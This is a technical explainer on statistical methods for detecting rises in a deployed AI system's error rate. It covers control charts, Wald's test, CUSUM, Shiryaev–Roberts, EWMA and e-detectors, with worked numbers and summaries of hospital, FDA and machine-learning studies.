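The best-documented use of control limits on AI outputs comes from the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, where a deep-learning model outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. Clinicians correct each outline and approve the final version. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) automatically saved the model's outline and the approved one, and measured the difference in four ways. The hospital's normal work thus produced a label for every output, covering 3,093 outlined regions in six months.

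To make the charts more sensitive, they set the limits at two standard deviations, or at equivalent percentiles when the data were not normal. They also adapted three run rules. Under one, a region counted as an outlier only if at least three of the four measures fell outside their limits. The other two flagged nine consecutive points on one side of the target, with a small tolerance, and six consecutive rises or falls.

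The charts flagged 93 outliers, and the team traced 12 of them to human error. The charts also signaled 16 shifts, including four for the humerus, the upper arm bone, that all came after a software upgrade. The moving average for the humerus left its limits, and clinicians noticed the same deterioration in their daily work. This is good evidence that a chart can detect a real regression after an update, but it doesn't show that the chart detected it before the clinicians did.

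The other 12 shifts were temporary, and some may have occurred by chance. When points are equally likely to fall on either side of the target, a run of nine on one side occurs about once every 511 points, though the tolerance makes such runs rarer. The number of outliers is also hard to interpret, because the team calculated the limits from the hospital's own monitoring data, and percentile limits leave up to 4.6% of those same points outside on each measure, however good the model is. Some baselines used little more than ten points. van Acht and colleagues did not test how often the charts miss real problems or raise false alarms. The corrections are also an imperfect measure of error, because the hospital had told clinicians not to spend much time on clinically unimportant flaws.

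At the Mayo Clinic, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, charted how often staff used 17 radiology algorithms. When the weekly count for two of the algorithms fell to zero, the team found that scans were no longer reaching them. A usage chart is good at catching that kind of failure, but it doesn't detect wrong answers from an algorithm that is still running. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* rejects control charts for its own setting because they require the correct answer soon after the prediction.

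A chart without alarms can also be weak evidence that nothing has changed. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model that predicts whether a patient's blood culture will reveal bacteria. They plotted one point a month for a year, found none outside the limits, and concluded that performance appeared stable. But each month had only about 250 patients, roughly 34 of them with a positive culture. They scored how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monthly scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 around an average of 0.78. Since a month at 0.68 raised no alarm, a lasting fall to that level could have gone unnoticed for some time.

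## The sequential answer: add up evidence across days

Unlike a daily chart, sequential methods carry evidence from one day to the next by keeping a running total of the labels' log-likelihood ratios. In the running example, each error adds 0.693 to the total and each correct output subtracts 0.0206.

### Wald's test

In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, the reviewers add up the contributions of the labels one at a time. They stop and conclude that the rate has risen if the total crosses an upper limit, or that it has not if the total crosses a lower limit. The limits depend on the two risks the operator accepts. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a rise to 4%, the upper limit is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and the lower limit is ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

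By Wald's approximation, this test takes about 315 labels on average if the rate is 2% and about 300 if it is 4%. An audit with the same two risks takes about 600, because it doesn't stop early when the evidence is clear. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two, averaging about 455 labels at 2.9%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same risks, sequential or not, has a lower average sample size at either of the two rates (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

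Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but an operator has to keep monitoring. Suppose the operator drops the lower limit and lets the total run. After 30 days at the normal error rate, the total will have fallen to about −38. If the error rate then doubles, the total gains about 1.6 a day and takes 24 days just to climb back to zero, so a long record of good performance would delay detection of the rise.

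### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, solved this problem in 1954 by restarting the test whenever the total fell to zero. The result is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If z is the contribution of the latest label, the rule is

new score = max(0, old score + z),

and the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A made-up sequence shows how it works:

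| Labels | Verdicts | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 30 correct | none, already at zero | 0 |
| 31 | error | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 32–41 | 10 correct | −0.206 | 0.487 |
| 42 | error | +0.693 | 1.180 |
| 43–142 | 100 correct | −1.180, then none | 0 |
| 143 | error | +0.693 | 0.693 |

Without the floor at zero, the hundred correct outputs would have lowered the score to −0.88, and the next errors would first have had to bring it back up to zero.

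With a threshold of about 4.9, the CUSUM gives a false alarm on a healthy system every 134 days on average, as often as the daily limit of ten errors does. Suppose reviewers find eight errors on Monday, nine on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday, all below the daily limit. Eight errors in 200 labels add 1.59 to the score and nine add 2.30, so the CUSUM raises an alarm on Wednesday, with a score of at least 5.47.

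The floor also spares the operator from guessing when a rise began, because the score always equals the evidence for a rise that started at whichever past point makes that evidence strongest. After an alarm, the last time the score left zero is an estimate of when the rise began. If that was just after a software release, the team can check the release first.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

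Page chose his rule because it was practical. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) notes that neither he nor Shewhart was looking for a provably best method. Proving that a rule is best requires a definition of "best", which is difficult because a rule can be quick to detect a rise on day 10 and slow to detect one on day 50.

In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Gary Lorden considered only rules whose average run length before a change is at least some chosen value, γ. He judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, when the change starts at the worst possible point and the data before it are as misleading as possible. He proved that as γ grows, the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the smallest that any of these rules can achieve. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), George Moustakides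 proved that the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every value of γ.

The CUSUM takes longest, on average, to detect a rise that begins when its score is at zero, because the score then has the furthest to climb. In the running example, with the threshold of 4.9, the average delay from zero is about 530 labels. A healthy system's score is often a little above zero, so the average delay for a rise that begins at a random moment is closer to 480 labels.

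Lorden's argument also explains where the delay comes from. Imagine that the operator starts a new one-sided Wald test at every label, each with only an upper limit h, and raises an alarm as soon as any of them crosses it. This procedure is identical to the CUSUM. While the system is healthy, each test has a probability of at most e^−h of ever crossing, and Lorden showed that the average run length of the whole collection is then at least e^h. After a rise, a test gains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, I, with each label on average, so it takes about h/I labels to reach h. Setting h = ln γ meets the false-alarm constraint and gives

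delay ≈ ln γ / I.

Lorden then proved that no rule can do better than this when γ is large.

However, it is better to calculate or simulate the run length for the actual error rates, and adjust the threshold until it fits, than to set the threshold to the logarithm of the run length. A run length of 134 days is 26,800 labels, and the logarithm of 26,800 is 10.2, more than twice the threshold of 4.9 that gives this run length. With a threshold of 10.2, a healthy system would give a false alarm about once in 73 years, and the average delay in detecting a doubling of the error rate would be 6 days.

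The proofs also require that the labels be independent, that the change be sudden and lasting, and that both error rates be known. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes that the classical optimality results apply to the exact likelihood ratio, and claims no optimality for its own approximation. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) adds that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for changes that end on their own, where an alarm raised after the change has ended is nearly as bad as no alarm.

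### How much faster it is than a daily chart

The table below compares the CUSUM with the daily limits of ten, eleven and twelve errors, at the same frequency of false alarms. Each CUSUM starts from zero, and its contributions are calculated for the rise in its column.

| Average run length at 2% | Delay at 4%: daily limit | Delay at 4%: CUSUM | Delay at 3%: daily limit | Delay at 3%: CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
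| 134 days | 3.6 days | 2.6 days | 12 days | 6.9 days |
| 395 days | 5.6 days | 3.3 days | 25 days | 9.2 days |
| 1,270 days | 9.3 days | 4.0 days | 54 days | 11.8 days |

In the first row, the CUSUM takes about 530 labels to detect a doubling of the error rate and about 1,380 to detect a rise to 3%. For each doubling, it prevents about 1,000 more wrong answers than the daily limit does. This advantage grows as the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. A daily limit needs a single extreme day to trigger it, and such days quickly become rarer as the limit rises, while the CUSUM can reach a higher threshold by collecting a little more of the same evidence.

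The figures assume that someone checks the score after every label, which accounts for part of the CUSUM's advantage in the first row. If the team checks only in the evening, it loses about half a day on average, and the CUSUM's delay for a doubling is 3.1 days, against 3.6 for the daily chart. The daily chart is nearly as good for an operator who mainly fears doublings and can accept three false alarms a year, but the CUSUM is clearly better for smaller rises or fewer false alarms.

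The operator can also use the gain to review fewer outputs. With a false alarm every 395 days, a CUSUM needs only about 105 labels a day to match the 5.6-day delay of a daily chart that uses 200.

### How the number of labels grows

The formula delay ≈ ln γ / I is too crude to plan with. At one false alarm a year, or one per 73,000 labels, it predicts a delay of 1,410 labels after the error rate doubles, but the actual average is about 650. The formula still shows how the delay depends on the size of the rise, the baseline error rate and the tolerance for false alarms.

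For small rises, the divergence is roughly

I ≈ (p₁ − p₀)² / (2p(1 − p)),

where p lies between the baseline p₀ and the higher rate p₁. Halving the rise therefore cuts the information in each label to about a quarter, and would roughly quadruple the delay if the threshold stayed the same. In the running example the penalty is smaller. With one false alarm a year, detecting a rise to 8% takes about 130 labels, a rise to 4% about 650 and a rise to 3% about 1,810. Going from 4% to 3% multiplies the labels by 2.8, partly because the divergence falls by a factor of 3.6 rather than 4, and partly because the operator can use a lower threshold. When each label carries less information, a healthy system's score moves more slowly and comes near the threshold less often in a year.

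Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/I to the detection delay, which is about 290 labels, or a day and a half, whatever the run length was before. An operator who now gets one false alarm a year can have one every ten years and still detect a doubling of the error rate in less than five days.

Detecting an increase takes many more labels when the baseline error rate is low. If the rate doubles, the divergence is about 0.39 times the baseline, so a baseline ten times lower gives a tenth of the information per label. The table below is based on one false alarm a year and 50,000 outputs a day.

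| Baseline and doubled rate | Divergence (nats per label) | Average delay with 200 labels a day | Extra wrong answers before the alarm | Labels a day for a delay of 3.3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.0079 | 650 labels (3.3 days) | 3,300 | 200 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 0.00077 | 3,800 labels (19 days) | 1,900 | about 2,000 |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 0.000077 | 15,000 labels (75 days) | 750 | about 20,000 |

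The last column shows that the operator needs ten times as many labels for each tenfold drop in the baseline to keep the delay and the yearly false alarm unchanged. At a baseline of 0.02%, reviewers would have to read 40% of the stream.

With reviews fixed at 200 a day, the delay grows less than tenfold at each step, again because the threshold can fall. At the lowest baseline the threshold is only 1.8, and three errors within about 1,500 labels are enough to trigger an alarm, compared with one error in 5,000 for a healthy system. The number of extra wrong answers even falls, since doubling a very low rate adds only ten a day. Whether a 75-day delay is acceptable therefore depends on how bad each error is. It may be tolerable for misspelled names, but for leaks of customer data the operator needs either far more labels or more informative ones, which the adaptive approach aims to provide.

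### Two alternatives to the CUSUM

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is another way to use past data. Each day the operator computes

new average = λ × today's error rate + (1 − λ) × old average,

and raises an alarm when the average crosses a limit. With λ = 0.2, today's sample has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The average varies only a third as much as the daily rate does. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, calls the method a geometric moving average and λ a forgetting factor.

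An EWMA suits a team that wants an estimate of the current error rate as well as an alarm, because it is expressed as a percentage, which most people find easier to read than a CUSUM score. It also doesn't require the operator to specify the higher rate, although a small λ suits small rises and a large λ suits large ones. Its weakness is that it can fall below the baseline after a run of unusually good days, so a later rise takes longer to push it to the limit.

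The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is closer to the CUSUM. Where the CUSUM keeps the evidence for the single most incriminating starting point, Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point. Its score starts at zero, and after each label the operator updates it by the rule

new score = (1 + old score) × L,

where L is 2 for an error and 0.98 for a correct output.

This makes the threshold easy to set. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that on a healthy system the score minus the number of labels averages zero, so a rule that raises an alarm at a score of B has an average run length of at least B labels. In the running example, one error can raise a score of R to at most 2(R + 1), so the average run length is also less than 2(B + 1). A threshold of 26,800 guarantees an average run length between 134 and 268 days, without any simulation. The corresponding guarantee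 for the CUSUM was off by a factor of about 200.

Moshe Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) gives a reason to prefer this family of methods. Pollak kept Lorden's limit on false alarms but judged a rule by its average delay when it had not raised an alarm before the change, taking the worst case only over when the change begins. He showed that a version of Shiryaev–Roberts with a random starting score has a delay that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible as false alarms become rarer. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that the ordinary version is best when the change comes a very long time after monitoring began.

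They explain the difference between the two criteria by imagining an adversary who decides when the change begins. Lorden's criterion applies if the adversary can see the data, and Pollak's applies if the adversary knows only how well the method performs. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) also arrives at Lorden's criterion by maximizing the delay over everything that could determine when the change occurs. An operator who worries about deliberate attacks has some reason to choose the CUSUM. For ordinary faults, whose timing doesn't depend on whether the score is zero, Shiryaev–Roberts is at least as sensible. The choice matters little in practice, since both methods have the same delay to a first approximation when false alarms are rare.

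Albert Shiryaev published a Bayesian version in 1963. It minimizes the average delay in detecting a change for a given probability of a false alarm, but it requires the operator to say how likely a change is at each step. A team that ships a risky update every week might be able to estimate that likelihood, but most operators have seen too few rises in error rates to do so.

### Evidence from inspection, hospitals and medical AI

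In *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously*, Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) developed the Bernoulli CUSUM, a version of the CUSUM for yes-or-no labels. They assumed that inspectors check every item and update the score after each one. They found that it detects changes in the error rate substantially faster than a p-chart on grouped items, and that it also outperforms a CUSUM on group totals. The second result shows that part of the benefit comes from not waiting for a group to fill up, rather than from accumulating evidence. They also showed that the method is equivalent to a CUSUM on the number of items between errors. This fixes the main defect of gap charts, because a run of fairly short gaps can raise an alarm even if no single gap is unusually short.

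The same mathematics applies when an AI operator's reviewers see only a sample of outputs. If they draw the outputs at random and label them in order, the labels form the kind of sequence the method assumes.

Hospitals have used related methods to study deaths. In 2003, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied sequential probability ratio tests to past records from children's heart surgery in Bristol, adult heart surgery, and the practice of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. They concluded that the test could have drawn attention to Shipman well before anyone identified him as a murderer.

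Their tests adjusted for each patient's risk. A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths without being a worse surgeon, so a death counted for less if the patient was already likely to die. An AI operator can do the same if some requests are known to be harder than others. An error on an easy request adds more to the score than an error on a hard one, so a busy day of hard requests no longer looks like a deterioration.

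A retrospective study of known scandals can show that the evidence was in the records, but it is less informative about how a live system would have performed. False alarms also increase with the number of people monitored, just as they increase with the number of languages when an operator charts each one separately. If a health service monitored 10,000 honest doctors and each one's chart gave a false alarm once a century on average, it would still have to investigate about 100 of them every year.

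Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), at the US Food and Drug Administration and several universities, ran the most direct test on AI in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each of several settings. In the simplest, a daily performance score averaged 0.86 and then fell to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their CUSUM subtracts a reference value k from each day's deviation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The deviation, k and the threshold are all measured in standard deviations.

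With k = 0.6 and a threshold of 4, the average delay was 26.5 days and false alarms came every 404 days. With k = 1 and the same threshold, false alarms came only every 8,197 days, but the delay rose to 184 days. Most of that delay comes from the choice of k. Prathapan and colleagues note that k is usually set to half the change one wants to detect. The fall from 0.86 to 0.83 is 0.6 standard deviations, so k should have been 0.3. At k = 0.6 the score has no tendency to rise after the change, and at k = 1 it tends to fall, so an alarm depends on chance variation. A standard approximation for normally distributed data suggests that k = 0.3, with the threshold raised to keep false alarms at one every 8,197 days, would have cut the delay from 184 days to about 39.

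They repeated the experiment with a small neural network, whose daily score measured how well it separated two classes. The average scores before and after the change matched those in the earlier experiment. With k = 1 and a threshold of 4, the delay was similar, at 160 days, but false alarms came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197. The most likely reason is that the network's scores were not exactly normally distributed, a problem that also causes extra false alarms in p-charts. An operator should therefore test a threshold on data from the actual system.

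A third experiment used a prize-winning model that detects cancer on mammograms. The researchers gave it 100 cancer-free exams a day and, after 60 days, began applying a noise-reducing filter to the images. The share of exams the model correctly cleared rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the CUSUM detected the change in 4.1 days on average, with an estimated 990 days between false alarms. This is encouraging because the change was modest and there were fewer labels than in the running example. But the change improved the measured score, and the team knew in advance that none of the patients had cancer, which a hospital would have to wait to learn. The 990-day estimate also pools many runs with healthy periods of only 60 days each, so it could not reflect problems that build up over months.

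### Both rates have to be fixed in advance

To calculate what each label contributes, the operator has to choose a baseline error rate and a higher rate. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that choosing the post-change value poorly can substantially reduce the power to detect the change. For error rates like those in the running example, the loss of power is small if the guess is reasonable. The table below gives the average delay at a run length of 134 days.

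| True rate after the rise | Daily limit of ten errors | CUSUM designed for 4% | CUSUM designed for 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 days | 7.7 days | 6.9 days |
| 4% | 3.6 days | 2.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 8% | 1.0 day | 0.7 days | 0.9 days |

Designing for the wrong rise delays detection by between a few hours and a day. Both CUSUMs still detect the rise sooner than the daily limit in every row, although for the rise to 8% this is true only if someone checks the score during the day. It is sensible to design for the smallest rise that would do real harm, because the CUSUM will then also detect larger ones quickly.

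The policy fails when the true rise is much smaller than the one it was designed to detect. With a CUSUM designed for a 4% error rate, each label adds zero to the score on average when the true rate is 2.9%. Below that rate, the score tends to fall, and an alarm again depends on chance, as in the simulations with k = 1.

Operators who can't choose one higher error rate to test for can test for many at once. Lorden proposed tracking the largest CUSUM score over all changes above a minimum size. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, to a first approximation, this does as well as a CUSUM designed for the true change when false alarms are rare. This method needs a somewhat higher threshold, because there are more ways for chance to produce a large score. It also needs more computation, because the simple update from one label to the next no longer works, but the amount is trivial for 73,000 labels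 a year.

An error in the baseline does more damage. If the operator believes the baseline is 2% when it has always been 2.5%, an easy mistake to make with fewer than 3,000 labels, a CUSUM with a planned run length of 395 days will give a false alarm every 40 days. The daily limit of eleven errors is less affected, with a false alarm every 80 days. The CUSUM is more sensitive to small differences from the assumed baseline, and it can't distinguish a small rise in errors from a small mistake in the baseline. Prathapan and colleagues identify the same limitation, noting that a hospital has to observe a period of normal performance before it can start monitoring. New AI systems often have no such period, because their operators change the model, the instructions or the users every few weeks. E-process versions of the CUSUM address this with a guarantee against false alarms that holds for every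 baseline up to the tolerable error rate.

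## The always-valid answer: a false-alarm guarantee without a known baseline

Aaditya Ramdas of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues have developed methods that, unlike a CUSUM, don't need a known baseline. The operator sets a tolerable error rate, and the false-alarm guarantee covers every system that stays at or below it. If the limit is 3%, for example, the guarantee holds whether the true rate is 1%, 2.9% or drifts between the two. It holds however often anyone checks the results, and the operator doesn't have to know in advance how large a rise will be.

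For deployed machine-learning models, the approach goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). They showed that an ordinary test loses its false-alarm guarantee when it is applied repeatedly. They drew yes-or-no observations with a true average of 60% and calculated a standard 90% lower confidence limit at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single sample size, the limit was above the true average about 10% of the time, as intended. But the share of runs in which this had happened at least once soon passed 10%, and it would reach 100% if the checks continued forever. Splitting the 10% error allowance among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test much less sensitive.

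### Betting against the system

The alternative is easiest to understand as a bet. The operator starts with one unit of play money and, before each label, stakes part of it on the output being wrong. Let τ be the tolerable error rate, and let L be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. After each label, the operator multiplies the money by

1 + λ(L − τ).

λ sets the size of the bet. The operator must choose it before seeing the label and keep it between 0 and 1/τ so that the money cannot become negative. With τ = 3% and λ = 0.344, an error multiplies the money by 1.33 and a correct output multiplies it by 0.99. A day of 200 labels leaves the operator with 41% of the morning's money if there are four errors and 137% if there are eight.

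If the next output has probability p of being wrong, the average multiplier is

p × (1 + λ(1 − τ)) + (1 − p) × (1 − λτ) = 1 + λ(p − τ).

This is at most 1 whenever p is at most τ, so while the system is safe, the money cannot grow on average, whatever bets the operator chooses. The argument requires only that, given everything seen so far, the chance of an error on the next label is at most τ. The labels need not be independent, and the error rate need not be constant.

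Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the system is safe, the probability that one unit of money ever grows to 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose the operator cashes out as soon as one unit has become 100. The average payout is still at most one unit, so the money can reach 100 for at most 1% of safe systems. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. An e-process is any running measure of evidence whose average, for a safe system, is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop.

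The best bet depends on r, the error rate after the rise. The money grows fastest when λ = (r − τ)/(τ(1 − τ)). Each error then multiplies the money by r/τ, and each correct output multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − τ). These are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms the CUSUM adds up, with the tolerable rate τ in place of the baseline. On average, each label increases the logarithm of the money by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and τ.

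Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives the growth lost by betting on the wrong error rate as the divergence between the true rate and the rate the operator bet on. Suppose the tolerable rate is 2% and the true rate has risen to 4%. A bet designed for 3% grows about 20% more slowly than the best bet. A bet designed for 8% tends to lose money, even though the system has got worse. Operators who can't predict the size of the rise can divide the money among several bets or adjust λ as labels come in. The false-alarm guarantee holds either way, because mixing bets that can't grow on average can't produce one that does.

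### Confidence sequences and harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas express the same idea as confidence limits. A confidence sequence is a series of limits, one after each label, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The operator can build one by betting against many candidate error rates in parallel. At any moment, the lower limit is the smallest rate against which the bet has not yet reached 1/δ.

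Their rule raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a chosen margin. The upper limit comes from an ordinary labeled sample. Uncertainty about the baseline then delays alarms instead of causing false ones. In the running example, a baseline measured on 3,000 labels has an upper limit of about 2.5%, so a margin of half a percentage point makes the tolerable rate 3%. The operator can also skip the baseline and choose a fixed tolerable rate.

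The margin reflects their main argument, that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it corrupted ones, with an alarm set for a 10-point rise in errors. Only one corruption, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In another, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did significant damage. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised alarms for all of these corruptions.

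The guarantee doesn't depend on what produces the system's outputs, so it can also cover a model that changes during use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to models that keep adjusting to new inputs. It also proposes a version that uses the model's own uncertainty instead of labels. That version is valid only if the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones about as well after the change as before, and an operator without labels can't check this.

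The original method is slow to detect a rise in errors in long-running systems. When the error rate can drift, the method's limits apply to the average rate since monitoring began. If a system has run for 30 days at 2% and the rate then doubles, the average takes another 30 days to reach 3%.

### E-detectors

A single bet has the same problem as a Wald test without a lower limit. It loses money during months of good performance, and when errors rise, it has to recover those losses before it can trigger an alarm.

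*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new one-unit bet at every label. The operator keeps all the bets running and raises an alarm when their total value reaches a threshold. The total follows the same update rule as the Shiryaev–Roberts score, with 1 + λ(L − τ) as the multiplier. Successes before the rise no longer matter much, because a bet that starts just after it has no losses to recover.

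The Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee carries over, because no bet grows on average while the system is safe. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 25,000, the average run length is at least 25,000 labels, or 125 days in the running example, for every system at or below the tolerable rate. This is weaker than a guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but more practical for a system that runs for years.

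Shin and colleagues illustrated the method with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a change from an average point difference of −1 or worse to one above +1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. They assumed that no difference exceeded 80 points, but didn't have to specify how the differences were distributed. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

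The method has several variants. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful changes in deployed models, with a detection delay that is shorter for larger rises. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work that supplements scarce labels with model predictions.

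### Tests on shifting data

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested the betting rule on three kinds of change. In the first, a system had to pick out images of house numbers from a stream of ordinary photographs, and the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The second used satellite images of places where land use changed over five years, and the third used readings from a ship's engine as its compressor wore out.

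Each test monitored the system at many settings of a decision threshold. The tolerable error rate and the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm were both 10%. For comparison, a simple rule raised an alarm whenever the observed error rate went above 10%. The table shows the results with one label per step and both methods using the last 50 labels to follow recent conditions.

| Data | Simple rule: average delay | Simple rule: settings with too many false alarms | Betting: average delay | Betting: settings with too many false alarms |
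|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 77 labels | 71% | 349 labels | none |
| Satellite images | 101 labels | 6% | 239 labels | none |
| Ship's engine | 146 labels | 9% | 394 labels | none |

The simple rule was two to five times as fast, but on the first dataset its false alarms made it useless. The betting rule gave no false alarms at any setting in 50 trials, although the guarantee allowed them in up to 10% of trials. This suggests that the operator gets more protection than they asked for and waits longer for an alarm as a result.

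Increasing the labels per step from one to ten cut the betting rule's delay on the house numbers from 349 steps to 176, but raised the number of labels used from 349 to 1,760. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger batches, because the errors were still increasing and a later alarm had a bigger rise to detect. These delays don't carry over to the running example, where errors are rarer and the rise is smaller.

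*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on ranks instead. It scores how unusual each new outcome is, for example by how far a prediction missed, and ranks that score among those from an earlier calibration period. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the ranks earns nothing on average. The bettor's running total of money is called a conformal martingale.

The standard version reacts to any change, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the current inputs, so that a mild input shift doesn't trigger an alarm. A second bet, on the inputs alone, helps the team find the cause of an alarm. If only the main bet has grown, the right answers for given inputs have probably changed. If both have grown, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data.

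With a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, this method had shorter average delays than Podkopaev and Ramdas's older method on data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. The delays were 116, 190 and 173 observations, against 537, 603 and 803. Most of the advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts and had a guaranteed average run length of 20,000. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143, against 111, 154 and 193.

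The size of a miss carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but a faster alarm from *WATCH* means that the system's behavior has changed in a way the weights can't explain, not that the error rate has passed the tolerable level. An operator who would accept a rise from 2% to 2.5% could still get an alarm for it. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct the theory behind the guarantee. They had left an assumption out of their main theorem, and later published a counterexample with three observations. They report that the assumption holds in the setting they tested, so their experiments are unaffected.

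### What the guarantee costs

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves a limit on detection delay like Lorden's for methods with such a guarantee. The delay is again ln γ / I, where I is now the divergence between the new error rate and the tolerable one. The paper also constructs an e-detector that reaches this limit without knowing the new rate.

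For a run length of 25,000 labels and a rise to 4%, the formula gives about 1,280 labels if the tolerable rate is 2%, and about 6,500, or a month of reviewing, if the tolerable rate is 3%. A CUSUM with the same run length and a known baseline of 2% needs 520 labels.

The guarantee seems to add a very long delay on these figures, but they compare a rough formula with an actual average. For a baseline of 2%, the formula would also give 1,280 labels for the CUSUM. The table below compares actual delays for independent labels. Both methods are designed for a rise to 4% and start from zero. The CUSUM's threshold gives an average run length of 25,000 labels at the rate in the first column.

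| Tolerable error rate | Formula | E-detector, alarm at 25,000 | CUSUM calibrated at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,280 labels | 610 labels | 520 labels |
| 2.5% | 2,590 labels | 1,050 labels | 900 labels |
| 3% | 6,500 labels | 2,100 labels | 1,750 labels |

At the same tolerable rate, the e-detector needs at most about a fifth more labels than the CUSUM, but its guarantee still holds if the labels are dependent or the error rate drifts while staying below the limit. Most of the difference between 520 and 2,100 labels comes from the tolerable rate. A label provides about a fifth as much evidence for distinguishing 4% from 3% as for distinguishing 4% from 2%, and a CUSUM calibrated at 3% slows down almost as much as the e-detector.

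Shin and colleagues also describe an e-detector that, like the CUSUM, follows the largest bet instead of the total. With an alarm threshold of 25,000, it needs about 1,180 labels to raise an alarm when the tolerable rate is 2% and 5,900 when it is 3%, close to what the formula gives. They note that this threshold can be far too strict, but lowering it safely requires good knowledge of how the healthy system behaves. Someone using the CUSUM claims to have that knowledge and can set the threshold at about 125. Shin and colleagues recommend following the total when that knowledge is missing.

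Not knowing the size of the rise adds a little more delay. If an operator divides each unit equally among three bets and one of them is designed for the true rate, the operator waits at most about 140 labels longer when the tolerable rate is 2%.

Someone used to the CUSUM can still object that the guarantee delays detection too much. With a tolerable rate of 3%, the e-detector takes more than ten days to flag a doubling from 2% to 4%, and the system gives about 10,000 extra wrong answers in that time. With a CUSUM calibrated at 2%, the total is about 2,600. If the healthy rate really is 2%, the e-detector is also protecting against false alarms that would hardly ever happen. Prinster and colleagues similarly criticize the stricter guarantee of a small chance of ever raising a false alarm, calling it overly strong for an operator who plans to monitor for a fixed period.

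But the CUSUM is this fast only because its user has assumed an exact baseline. If the healthy error rate is really 3%, which this operator has declared acceptable, a CUSUM designed to tell 4% from 2% gives a false alarm about every eight days instead of every 125. The team would then have to raise the threshold, which lengthens the detection delay.

The reply is convincing for an operator who doesn't know the baseline, but it doesn't justify a high tolerable rate. An operator who has measured the baseline on 3,000 labels can set that rate at 2.5% and detect the doubling in about five days. One with a long and stable record can set it close to 2%, where the two methods differ by half a day. The e-detector is most useful to a team that releases new models too often to measure a baseline. The team can start monitoring with the first label after each release, as long as someone has decided what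 error rate is acceptable.

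## The automated answer: machine graders with a small human sample

All the methods so far use the same 200 human labels a day. A machine grader is an AI model that can label all 50,000 outputs. Netflix used graders this way in experiments with short AI-written explanations of why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and that a grader checked each one before members could see it.

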